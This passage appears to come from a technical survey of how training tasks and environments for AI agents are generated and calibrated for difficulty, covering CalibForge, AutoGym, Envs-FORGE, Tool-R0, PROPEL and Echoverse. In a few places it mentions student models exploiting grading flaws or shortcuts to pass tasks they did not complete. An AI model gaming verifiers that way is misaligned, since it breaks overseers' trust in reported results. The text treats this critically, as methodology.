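This is compatible with the Gym-Anything result, because the training methods differ. Gym-Anything's student learned by imitation, which can teach where to find a program's commands. According to Yao and colleagues, RL mainly changes habits. In their terminal trajectories, habits such as repeating commands predicted whether the agent succeeded (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) much better than the presence of particular skills did (0.55).

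Their own experiments also support broad coverage before RL. They trained one model to imitate each of two sets of about 13,600 trajectories, one covering few skills and the other many. The two models scored about the same at first, but after identical RL, the one trained on many skills scored much higher.

The software probably matters too. Debugging and data processing in a terminal use many of the same commands, so a habit learned in one is useful in the other. A radiology viewer and an accounting system have much less in common. Four categories of terminal work may therefore be enough where four desktop programs would not be.

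Yao and colleagues found few clean tasks in TermiGen, but in Meng and colleagues' distillation comparison, the student trained on it scored 27.7%, second only to the student trained on CalibForge. This suggests that a capable teacher can produce useful trajectories even on flawed tasks.

The RIVER filter kept tasks from all eight categories, so the main comparison shows only that fewer, cleaner tasks can be enough when they still cover the same range. Szot and colleagues varied coverage only among tasks whose reference solution had passed the verifier. A direct test would vary coverage and verifier quality together in RL on desktop programs, which none of these experiments did.

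### Keeping training tasks out of the test

Tasks generated from the same seeds can be near-copies of one another. If a student model trains on a task about SkyHigh Surveyors' October flights and is tested on the November ones, a high score may only show that it memorized the procedure. A random split would divide many such pairs between the training and test sets.

Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of instructions within each program and sort them by similarity into eight categories. The team accepts pairs in category 3, where the tasks share some steps but have different goals. The model placed 2,847 of 434,699 pairs (0.65%) in categories 4 to 8, which cover tasks that are nearly interchangeable, reworded, duplicated, or contained in one another.

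Two tasks that look different may still have to go on the same side of the train-test split, because both overlap with a third. For example, task A might ask for the October total, task B for a list of flights by pilot, and task C for both. The team therefore draws a graph with a line between every flagged pair and assigns each connected group as a whole to training or testing. There were 10,618 groups, of which 94.3% contained a single task, and the final split has 9,720 training tasks and 2,500 test tasks. In a manual check, the method had flagged some harmless pairs but missed few real overlaps.

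Overlap with outside benchmarks needs a separate check. Meng and colleagues removed any task whose instruction shared 14 consecutive words with a benchmark task, then looked for similar test code, matching output paths and other signs of a common origin.

Grouping tasks by similarity still leaves the same programs, and often the same data, in both the training and test sets. Gym-Anything's main test therefore measures how well a student handles new tasks in familiar programs. A stricter rule would keep all descendants of a seed in the same set. But Gym-Anything's amplifier receives all of a program's seeds when it generates each new task, so this rule would require splitting by program, as in the experiment where recovery fell to 22% to 27%. Shared seeds can also carry a grading flaw into both sets. A student that learned to exploit the flaw in training would then also pass test tasks it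 hadn't completed.

A model tested on apps it never trained on can still benefit if the same generator made both the training and test apps. Szot and colleagues tested their models on four new SynthAPI apps and on outside benchmarks. With the varied mix, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 1.5% to 63.0% on the new apps, from 26.4% to 56.2% on AppWorld, and from 71.8% to 75.5% on ASTRA-Bench. The new apps left more room for improvement, but the model had probably also learned how SynthAPI designs its tools and phrases its requests, which helps much less with software written by others.

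## Difficulty as a relation between a task and a solver

A task is difficult for a solver if the solver rarely passes it even though the task is solvable and correctly graded. An agent that can filter Aerobridge's flights by operator and month will nearly always get the October total right, while one that misreads small text on screen may never do so. Calling a task "hard" therefore means little unless the developer also names the solver.

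### Length, obscurity and brokenness

Developers often use length as a substitute for difficulty because it is easy to measure. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the original OSWorld.

Length makes a task harder for a solver that can't undo its mistakes. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 30-step task 74% of the time but a 300-step task only 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the 300-step task 74% of the time.

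The number of steps also depends on the solver, and some trajectories are long because the solver is struggling. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran many agents on the same 52 tasks from the newer OSWorld benchmark. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting averaged 53 batches of actions and scored 76.9%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort averaged 168 batches and scored 59.9%. On the original OSWorld, an older Gemini model took about 33 steps per task at medium reasoning effort but 56 at low effort, because it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

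A task that takes more steps does not always lead the solver to reason more. Meng and colleagues compared collections of terminal tasks and found that their teacher model's median trajectory was longest on CLI-Gym, at 28 steps, compared with 21 on their own CalibForge tasks. But the teacher wrote more reasoning on the CalibForge tasks, with a median of 5,300 tokens compared with 4,000 on CLI-Gym.

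A task can also be hard because the instruction is unclear about what the user wants. AutoGym sets this on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a user wants to know whether a student group's attrition rate meets an accreditor's limit. At 0.2, the question names the rate, the group and the accreditor. At 0.9, it is just "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?" Noronha and colleagues check that the solver can find whatever a question leaves out, which helps keep the task solvable, but "ready" could also refer to staffing or paperwork. A solver that checks those instead has misinterpreted the question, though it may still be able to calculate an attrition rate.

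Finally, a task can look hard because it is broken, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists faulty websites, virtual machines and checkers among the causes. AutoGym's records give an idea of the size of the effect. In its harder configuration, about 200 of the 350 candidate tasks (57%) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 before repair, and 109 of the 280 surviving tasks (39%) were hard afterwards. The system discarded only 70 tasks, so repair must have made at least 20 or so of the hard ones easier. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143.

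### A solver is more than a model

The harness, the reasoning effort and the budget all affect the pass rate. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on OSWorld with two harnesses. At low effort it scored 61.8% through a direct connection and 75.6% through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. At medium effort the order reversed, with 75.6% through the direct connection and 67.6% through Codex. A developer who measures difficulty with one setup and trains with another may therefore find that different tasks are hard in training.

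The features that make a task hard vary between models too. On Gym-Anything's test set, screen complexity barely affected Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 25.3% of tasks in programs with simple screens and 21.6% in programs with complex ones. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, with 2 billion parameters, passed 3.2% of tasks in programs with simple screens and none in programs with complex ones.

### Which pass rates teach

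Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, a group of rollouts teaches the model something only if some pass and others fail. Suppose the learner passes a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Learner's pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
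|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a 95% pass rate gives mixed groups as often as one with a 5% pass rate. At a 1% pass rate, a learner that samples eight rollouts per group needs about 13 groups, or just over 100 rollouts, to get one mixed group. If a rollout costs $16, as on Gym-Anything's hardest tasks, each useful group costs more than $1,600.

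However, a rare success has a larger effect. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while two successes get +1.73 each. The formula therefore describes how often the learner learns from a task, but not how much it learns.

A mixed group also doesn't prove that a task is sound. If a task is impossible but its verifier accepts 5% of failed attempts, 34% of groups of eight will be mixed, the same as for a sound task with a 5% pass rate. A developer can't distinguish the two from the rewards alone. The formula doesn't apply when the reward gives partial credit, because eight failed attempts can then have different scores.

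### Why distillation is different

In distillation, only the teacher has to pass the task. A teacher with pass rate $q$ succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. With four attempts, this probability is 94% if the teacher passes half the time and 19% if it passes 5% of the time. The best tasks are probably ones the teacher can do and the student can't, since a student learns little from imitating what it already does reliably.

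Gym-Anything's student model, Qwen3-VL-2B, passed 1.6% of the test tasks before training. If its pass rate was similar on the training tasks, at most 12% of groups of eight rollouts would have contained both passes and failures, so RL would have wasted most of its rollouts. Distillation still raised the model's test pass rate to 4.4%.

The teacher's pass rate determines how many trajectories there are, but not how useful they are. Aggarwal and colleagues compared five teachers on four programs. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest teacher, with an average score of 53.5, and its student scored 19.3. Kimi K2.5 scored 39.8, but its student scored 25.3, the highest of the five students. One possible reason is that Kimi's trajectories include its full reasoning, which the other models don't provide.

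### CalibForge: revising a task until solvers disagree

CalibForge, released in August 2026 and revised in October, tries to give each task a suitable difficulty while an agent is still writing it. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, starts from a clue, a short note naming a field, some skills and some tools. It then searches documentation, bug reports and programming forums for a real engineering problem that fits the clue. For a clue about recovering binary data, it made 24 searches, rejected one idea as too shallow and another as too close to existing tasks, and chose to write about a power failure that corrupted a weather station's sensor log.

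The agent then writes the instruction, the environment and the tests. The system checks that every test fails in the untouched environment, and the agent solves its own task in a fresh sandbox. Separate solvers attempt the task only after both steps are complete. Each solver gets one attempt per round, with a limit of 100 steps and 30 minutes.

Meng and colleagues use two rules for keeping a task. In multi-solver calibration, three different models attempt it, and the outcomes $y_1, y_2, y_3$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) must satisfy

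$$0 < y_1 + y_2 + y_3 < 3$$

so at least one model passes and at least one fails. In contrastive calibration, a designated strong solver must pass and a designated weak one must fail:

$$y_{\text{strong}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_{\text{weak}} = 0$$

The strong solver is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same model as the author, and the weak one is the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the outcomes don't fit the rule, the author reads the solvers' trajectories, revises the task, checks it again and sends it back, for up to 50 rounds.

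Three examples show what these revisions do. In the first, a strong and a weak solver had to repair corrupted transaction records, and both passed because the instruction described the two kinds of corruption. The author removed the description, so the solvers had to diagnose the damage from the data. In the next round, the strong solver passed and the weak one failed.

In the second example, three solvers compared two exports of a customer database, one of which had an extra column. All three failed because they reported that a customer's record had changed when it contained the new field. The verifier counted the new column only as a change to the table. After the author added this rule to the instruction, two of the three passed.

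In the third case, the weak solver passed a task to secure a password vault and the strong solver failed it. The strong solver had encrypted all the sensitive fields together, which was valid, but the verifier was written to check for separate fields. The author made the verifier more flexible, and a later round produced the desired outcome.

Only the first revision was really about difficulty. The other two fixed broken tasks that had already passed validation and the author's own attempt.

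### What the retention figures can show

Of the candidates that entered contrastive calibration, 19% met the rule on the first probe. Most often, both solvers passed. The share that had met the rule at least once rose to 54% by the fifth probe and 93% by the twentieth. The system eventually kept 96% of the candidates. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that revision corrects most mismatches between a task and the target difficulty.

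But with one attempt per solver in each round, a task can meet the rule by luck. Suppose both solvers pass a task half the time, so that it doesn't separate them. The strong solver will pass while the weak one fails in 25% of rounds, which gives the task a 76% chance of meeting the rule within five rounds. Even a task that both solvers pass 98% of the time would have a 63% chance of meeting the rule within 50 rounds if nobody changed it.

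If every candidate had a constant 19% chance of meeting the rule on each probe, 65% would meet it within five probes and 98.5% within twenty. Those figures are higher than the reported ones, so repeated probing alone could produce faster progress than CalibForge achieved. Candidates presumably differ, though. Suppose 15% of them have a 60% chance on each probe and the rest have an 11.5% chance. Without any revision, 19% would meet the rule on the first probe, 54% within five and 93% within twenty, which match the published figures.

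The retention curve can't show that tasks were kept because of the revisions, although the examples suggest that some revisions were very useful. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes can vary between attempts and say that they used single attempts to limit costs. There were also record-keeping errors. An audit of 1,300 multi-solver tasks found 37 that the system had kept although they didn't meet the rule.

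### The training comparisons

The better evidence comes from training. The team used the same clues to write four sets of 1,300 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice, and the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the successful trajectories.

| How the tasks were written | Trajectories kept | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 2,466 | 17.60% ± 0.99 |
| Feedback from one solver, with no target | 2,493 | 23.97% ± 1.98 |
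| Revised until three solvers disagree | 2,425 | 29.21% ± 1.12 |
| Revised until strong passes and weak fails | 2,561 | 30.71% ± 2.28 |

The margins are standard errors over three runs. Both calibrated sets beat validation alone by more than five standard errors, so the benefit of the whole process seems real. They beat feedback from one solver by just over two standard errors, so that advantage is less certain. The two rules did about equally well. The standard errors don't measure how much the scores would change if the team wrote four new sets of tasks.

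The number of trajectories doesn't explain the gap, since the multi-solver set had the fewest. Unsolvable tasks can't explain much of it either, since the teacher passed at least 93% of its 2,600 attempts on every set, including the one with validation alone. The contrastive tasks had the highest yield, 98.5%, so they were very easy for the teacher. This fits the rule, which requires the same model to pass, and it suits distillation.

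It is unclear which part of the process helped. Unlike the one-solver set, the calibrated sets have an explicit target, more solvers, and models other than the author's. The loop may also have removed shortcuts that let a solver pass without doing the work, which would improve the trajectories without making the difficulty better suited to the student. To isolate the effect of revision, the team would need another set in which solvers repeatedly probe each unchanged task until it meets the rule. If that set trained the student equally well, the benefit would come from selection.

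For RL, the team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO on 1,024 tasks from each of three sources: the combined calibrated collections, validation alone, and one-solver feedback. Each group had 16 rollouts, and the training kept groups in which every rollout had the same outcome. Over the first 280 steps, the calibrated tasks generally gave higher scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the advantage became clearer later.

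This supports calibration only indirectly, because the learner wasn't one of the solvers that tested the tasks. The Qwen model might fail every attempt at a task that DeepSeek-V4-Flash fails and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes. Counting the mixed groups in each training run would show whether the calibrated tasks suited this learner better.

Distillation on CalibForge's full collection also raised this Qwen3.5 model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 35.6% to 47.6%, half the gain of the weaker 30-billion-parameter student.

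### How hard AutoGym's tasks are, and for whom

Noronha and colleagues measured difficulty more thoroughly, with eight rollouts per task. They called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30, medium from 0.30 to 0.80, and easy above that. They compared tasks from two AutoGym configurations with tasks by human experts and tasks from the older generator Agent World Model. All the tasks used the same seven tools. The solvers were Claude Opus 4.6 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

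| Task set | Opus 4.6: hard / medium / easy | gpt-oss-120b: hard / medium / easy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 4.0 / 6.0 / 90.0% | 9.0 / 13.0 / 78.0% |
| Human experts | 21.5 / 12.4 / 66.1% | 40.0 / 20.0 / 40.0% |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 10.0 / 34.7 / 55.3% | 33.4 / 40.5 / 26.1% |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39.0 / 10.0 / 51.0% | 70.0 / 17.0 / 13.0% |

Of the Agent World Model tasks, 90% were easy for Opus and 78% were easy even for the weaker model. So either model would produce few mixed groups on these tasks, no matter how well the software and grading worked.

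The higher AutoGym settings nearly quadrupled the share of tasks that were hard for Opus. The share of medium tasks fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, while the share of easy tasks hardly changed, so the new settings in effect mostly replaced medium tasks with hard ones. The team describes the result as "a substantially greater concentration near the model's capability frontier", but the drop in medium tasks doesn't support that description.

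For RL with groups of eight, a sound task with a pass rate between 30% and 80% gives a mixed group at least 83% of the time. A hard task also gives one 83% of the time if its pass rate is 20%, but never does if its pass rate is zero. The three bands don't distinguish these two kinds of hard task, so the lower settings may well be better for training either model.

The higher settings also combined more complex reasoning with vaguer questions and more distractors, so some of the extra difficulty may come from obscurity.

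The team argues that the tasks measure ability and not just noise because 61% of the harder set was medium or easy for Opus, compared with only 30% for gpt-oss-120b. This is good evidence about the tasks that Opus passes, but weaker evidence about the 39% that were hard even for Opus, because a broken task would also fall into that group. For those tasks, the argument depends mainly on the human inspectors who checked every surviving task.

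AutoGym can also target a particular model's weaknesses. After finding that gpt-oss-120b often made mistakes with dates and schedules, the team generated 92 tasks involving them. About 89% were easy for Opus, and every task that wasn't easy for Opus was hard for gpt-oss-120b. Nine tasks were hard only for gpt-oss-120b. The targeting only partly worked, because 58.7% of the tasks were easy for gpt-oss-120b too.

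The difficulty measurements don't yet show which settings train a better agent. AutoGym's only training experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and a separate set of 600 instruction-following tasks. The reward rose over 500 steps of GRPO, but AutoGym reports no comparison with easier or harder tasks.

### CUA-World-Long and its changing scores

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted a test harder than the other tasks in CUA-World, the collection they made with Gym-Anything. For each of their 200 programs, a strong agent first attempted existing tasks. Another agent then studied the trajectories to find out why pass rates were low, and wrote one new task meant to be harder. Its eight guidelines called for realistic data, real-world relevance and results that a verifier can judge objectively, among other things.

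The project page gives an example from 3D Slicer, a program for viewing medical scans. The agent never passed in 34 trajectories, mainly because it kept scrolling through a scan looking for the perfect slice and never placed a measurement. Aggarwal and colleagues used this weakness to design the new task. Such a task may be hard mainly for agents with the same habit, and an agent that picks a reasonable slice could find it much easier.

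The team then checked by hand that all 200 tasks were set up correctly and met the guidelines, and had the agent revise those that didn't. This is a stronger check than most generated tasks get. But nobody had completed every task, so some could still have been impossible.

The first scores date from April 2026. A pass requires a perfect checklist score, while the average score includes partial credit.

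| Solver | Limits per task | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 500 steps or $5 | 36.2 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 steps or $5 | 20.5 | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 500 steps or $5 | 33.9 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 500 steps or $5 | 22.7 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,000 steps | 38.7 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,000 steps | 55.5 | 27.5% |

GPT-5.4 went from last place to first when the team removed the $5 cost limit. Under the limit, it could afford fewer than 100 steps. Without it, GPT-5.4 averaged 242 steps and about $18 per task, while Gemini averaged 1,300 steps and about $16. The team also had a second model review the trajectory whenever Gemini stopped and tell Gemini what was missing. This raised Gemini's pass rate from 11.5% to 14.0%, so some of the difficulty came from agents that stopped too early.

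These scores were out of date within months. In September 2026, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on CUA-World, and called for harder tasks. They used 26 tasks chosen to represent a pool of 143, which apparently came from the long set. If so, the score should be compared with GPT-5.4's average of 55.5, which also includes partial credit. It isn't comparable with the 27.5% pass rate, because an agent that missed one 10-point item in every task would average 90 without passing any.

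The later score also helps to settle whether the tasks were hard or broken. In the April tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored close to zero on about a quarter of the long tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged above 90 on 26 tasks, so it could have scored zero on at most two of them. Most of the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash did so poorly on were therefore probably difficult for it, not impossible.

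## Curricula that change as the agent learns

CUA-World-Long became much easier for newer agents within months, and tasks can also become much easier for a single agent as it trains on them. When the agent's pass rate on a set of tasks rises from 20% to 99%, the share of its eight-rollout groups that contain both passes and failures falls from 83% to 8%. CalibForge can't prevent this because it adjusts each task to solvers that don't change.

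Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded such a decline in *SynCo*, where they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B together, one to generate mathematics problems and the other to attempt each problem four times. They then divided 2,940 problems into tenths, in the order the generator wrote them. The share of problems with mixed outcomes, where the solver succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, fell from 31.3% in the first tenth to 9.5% in the last. The share that the solver got right every time rose from 34.4% to 59.9%. The generator's reward had favoured problems with mixed outcomes throughout, so even a generator that adapts can fall behind the learner.

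### Unsupervised environment design

Researchers worked on this problem in simple simulated worlds before anyone trained language-model agents this way. In 2020, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named it unsupervised environment design. An algorithm called the designer lays out a world, such as a maze, and a learner practises in it. Rewarding the designer whenever the learner fails encourages challenging mazes, but it also encourages impossible ones, such as a maze with a wall all the way around the goal, which teach the learner nothing.

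Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the designer for the gap between the two agents' average scores $U$, which they call regret:

$$\text{regret} = U_{\text{antagonist}} - U_{\text{learner}}$$

In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the designer gets no reward. The designer earns a high reward only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't yet. CalibForge applies the same logic with fixed solvers, requiring that a strong one pass and a weak one fail.

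### Envs-FORGE: harder, easier or different

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start from 100 terminal tasks. The current model attempts each one several times, which gives an estimated pass rate $\hat{p}$. The system then considers six ways to rewrite the task. It can make the task harder, easier, or different at about the same difficulty, and in each case it can stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. It predicts the new pass rate and scores each option by how close that prediction is to 50%:

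$$\tilde{p} = \hat{p} + \Delta\gamma, \qquad F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for a different one. $\gamma$ is 1 if the skills stay the same and 0.65 if they change. The system keeps $\tilde{p}$ between 0 and 1. The paper treats the choice as an integer program, which allows extra conditions such as skill quotas, but with six options per task it mostly means picking the highest score.

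One seed task required the agent to run a logging service on a Linux machine, route and rotate its logs, and detect when the service kept restarting. The model never passed, so the system chose an easier version and predicted a 25% pass rate. The new task supplies a file of log records and requires the agent to find the restart loops and recent errors in it. This keeps the log analysis, but an agent can now pass without running a service. Another seed required the agent to merge three data files. The model always passed, so the new version was made harder with rules about sorting, missing values and quotation marks.

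A language model rewrites the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and container together. The system accepts the result only if the reference solution passes the new tests. This check doesn't show that the new task has the intended difficulty. The team didn't measure pass rates again after the rewrite, so the 25-point shift is an assumption.

A seed with a pass rate of 0 or 1 can score at most 0.458, so 100 such seeds would total at most 45.8. The published total score was 49.9, so the model seems to have always passed or always failed most of the seeds, and the predicted pass rates for most of the new tasks must have been near 25% or 75%. If those predictions were right, the new tasks would still suit RL well, because at either rate 90% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures.

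The team trained Qwen 3.5 35B with GRPO on 100 tasks from each of four methods. The three baselines each apply a fixed procedure to every seed: write a close variant (few-shot prompting), a related task (Self-Instruct), or a deeper or broader task (Evol-Instruct).

| Source of the training tasks | Terminal-Bench core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
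| Few-shot prompting | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks, but the best fixed recipe on each achieved 65% to 74% of Envs-FORGE's gain. The remaining differences are 1.3 to 2.4 points, reported without margins of error. Wu and colleagues leave to future work a run of the same system with the selector switched off, which would isolate the effect of the selection step. They also rewrote the seeds only once, before a single pass of training, so the experiment tests a one-time adjustment of the tasks to the learner rather than a curriculum that keeps changing as the agent learns.

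### Tool-R0: a reward for middling pass rates

In *Tool-R0* (2026), Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues repeat the adjustment over several rounds and train the generator itself. The generator and the solver start as copies of the same small model. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator receives a domain, such as travel, and a number of tools. It writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call.
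2. The solver attempts the request eight times. The generator's reward depends partly on the share of attempts, $\hat{p}$, that match its own answer.
3. After 50 training steps, the generator stops learning and writes 10,000 tasks. Filters reduce them to 2,000, ordered from easy to hard.
4. The solver trains on these tasks for 50 steps, and the next round begins with the improved solver.

The difficulty part of the generator's reward is

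$$r_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if no attempt matches} \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le \hat{p} \le 0.75 \\ \exp\left(-\dfrac{d^2}{2 \times 0.12^2}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance from $\hat{p}$ to the nearer edge of the band. A task that the solver passes once or seven times in eight earns 0.58, and one it always passes earns 0.11. The zero for tasks without a single match deals with the problem of impossible mazes.

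The system compares the solver's tool call with the generator's without running either, so these tasks have an instruction and an answer key but no software or start state. If the generator writes a wrong call, the system grades the solver against it.

After three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8. The same model scored between 43.6 and 46.1 after training on four existing data sets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only about 4.5 points. In a longer test, smaller models stopped improving or got slightly worse after around the third round.

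In the ablations, adapting the difficulty accounted for about a quarter of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain, since the model still reached 41.7 with a generator that never learned. It reached 43.5 without the difficulty reward, and only 44.1 when the reward had sharp cutoffs at the edges of the band instead of gradual slopes. Nearly all the benefit of this reward therefore seems to depend on partial credit for tasks just outside the band. The team has not yet published a full analysis of how much results vary between runs.

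### A probe in place of the solver

Making eight attempts at a task is practical when each attempt is a short answer. But when the task is to repair a bug in a large program, one attempt can take tens of minutes, and a generator may need feedback on thousands of tasks. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL, which runs the solver on one batch of tasks in advance and then trains the generator without the solver.

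First, an untrained generator writes a batch of tasks, and the solver attempts them to identify which fall in a target band, normally one to three passes out of eight. The team then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether a task will fall in the band from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes the task. During RL, the frozen copy processes each new task, and the probe's score becomes the generator's reward. Invalid tasks get a fixed penalty. Finally, the solver attempts a fresh sample of tasks to check whether more of them now fall in the band.

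The probes were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, was between 59% and 66%. Even so, the share of useful tasks rose in every domain:

| Domain and solver | Tasks in the band before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a program from examples, 3B solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Inferring a program from examples, 7B solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, 3B solver | 24.7% | 41.9% |
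| Mathematics, 7B solver | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Planting bugs in familiar repositories, 27B solver | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Planting bugs in new repositories, 27B solver | 9.8% | 19.6% |

For the bugs, the solver made only three attempts, and the band was one or two passes.

For the program-inference tasks with the 3B solver, the team also trained a generator directly on the real solver's results. This took 53,664 solver attempts and raised the useful share to only 14.0%, while the probe needed 22,592 attempts and reached 20.0%. Surprisingly, the probe did better even though its predictions were inaccurate. One possible reason is that the direct reward was 1 or 0, and mostly 0 at first, while the probe gave every valid task a graded score.

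The doubling on new repositories is less impressive in detail. It comes from a single training run and compares 6 useful bugs out of 61 with 29 out of 148. Bugs that the solver always fixed fell from 72.1% to 19.6% of the total, but bugs it never fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%. The generator mainly learned to write harder bugs, and a minority of them were useful. The bugs the solver never fixed are still solvable, because restoring the original code repairs them. Some may also be learnable, because a solver that fixes a bug 10% of the time would fail all three attempts 73% of the time.

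Training against a fixed probe also made the tasks less varied. For the 3B solver, the share of program-inference tasks about sorting rose from 32% to 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced it only to 69%. Wolf and colleagues then collected valid tasks that the probe had wrongly rated as useful and trained a second probe to recognize them. In one run, this brought the largest topic's share back to 32%, but the share of useful tasks fell from 20.0% to 15.3%.

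The solver stays fixed in these experiments, so the results show how many tasks suit a particular model. Wolf and colleagues leave a changing solver to future work. The probe would presumably need new labels as the solver improved, and producing them would require some of the work that the probe saves.

### Can a generator judge difficulty in advance?

If the generator could predict which tasks will be useful, the process would need even less compute. SynCo tested this by asking the generator for problems that the solver would solve in some attempts but not others, and having it label each problem's difficulty before the solver saw it.

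| Generator's label | Problems | Average success rate | Mixed outcomes | Always solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 630 | 0.625 | 16.8% | 53.0% | 30.2% |
| Middle band | 1,926 | 0.607 | 16.0% | 51.1% | 32.8% |
| Hard or too hard | 363 | 0.484 | 16.0% | 39.9% | 44.1% |

The labels contain some information about difficulty and almost none about usefulness. Problems labelled hard had a lower success rate, but only because fewer of them were always solved and more were never solved.

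An average success rate near 50% can therefore be misleading. If the solver had a 48.4% chance of solving each problem labelled hard, 87% of its groups of four attempts would contain both successes and failures. Only 16% did, so most problems were either within the solver's ability or beyond it. Some problems in the last column may also have wrong answer keys, although Yang and colleagues filtered out keys that independent solutions didn't support.

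These are reasoning problems, and mixed outcomes could be more common in long agent tasks, which offer more chances for a random slip. But the untrained bug generator in PROPEL also produced few mixed outcomes. The result is a reason to question the predictions in Envs-FORGE, which assume that a harder version of a task lowers the pass rate by a moderate amount, because the model may never pass the harder version of a task it always passed.

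The probe results suggest that a generator's activations contain more information about usefulness than its stated labels do. The comparison is loose because the models and domains differ, and because the probes were trained on thousands of solver outcomes.

Training the generator on real outcomes did little to solve the problem either. In the part of training where both versions have valid records, 14.5% of SynCo's problems had mixed outcomes, compared with 13.7% when the generator stayed fixed. The solver still did better, averaging 78.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 75.9% with the fixed generator and 72.4% before training. More than half of the 2.9-point advantage over the fixed generator comes from four extra problems on two small competition sets, because the average weights every benchmark equally. On four larger benchmarks, the solver got 56 more problems right out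 of 3,438. The gain is probably real but small, and the slightly higher share of mixed outcomes may not have caused it.

### Echoverse: repairing the environment first

PAIRED used a simulator that could be trusted to work. In *Echoverse* (July 2026), Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that generated software starts out with faults in the environment, the tasks and the verifier, so a failed attempt may reveal nothing about the agent. Their system therefore revises all three in response to observed failures.

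The team built ten imitation applications, including a bank, an email service and a lodging site, and two collections of pages that each drill one kind of control. When an agent fails a task, other agents check whether the goal is reachable through the interface, whether the records it mentions exist, and whether the verifier tested the right thing. They group failures with a common cause and repair the application, the task or the verifier, but a repair must never reduce what the task requires. Only the failures that remain count as weaknesses of the agent.

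One repair can make many tasks usable. On the lodging site, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so their bookings kept the default number and failed. Fixing the control raised the share of those bookings that agents could complete from 48% to 78%. In a forum application, agents solved none of one set of 37 tasks before repairs and 36 afterward. In a chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting the mismatch raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

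Pandya and colleagues note that a person might use a control like the guest control without trouble. Real websites have awkward controls too, and an agent that trains only on repaired ones may not learn to cope with them.

A 9-billion-parameter model's average score on 14 test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1% after it imitated GPT-5.4's successful trajectories in all twelve environments. Three experiments examine what makes the environments useful.

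The team calls an environment deep if it supports every step of the workflows its tasks require and each workflow leaves a result that a verifier can check. They trained one model on deep imitations of two websites and another on shallow ones, then tested both on the live sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the score rose from 80% to 85% with deep training and fell to 75% with shallow training. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it rose from 48% to 65% with deep training and didn't change with shallow training. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so the five-point drop on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks and is weak evidence that shallow environments do harm. The Hugging Face result is stronger evidence that depth helps, although the two training sets were not exactly matched.

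The agents had trouble with date pickers and nested search filters, so the team generated many versions of each control and kept some designs for testing only.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar date pickers | Unfamiliar filters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
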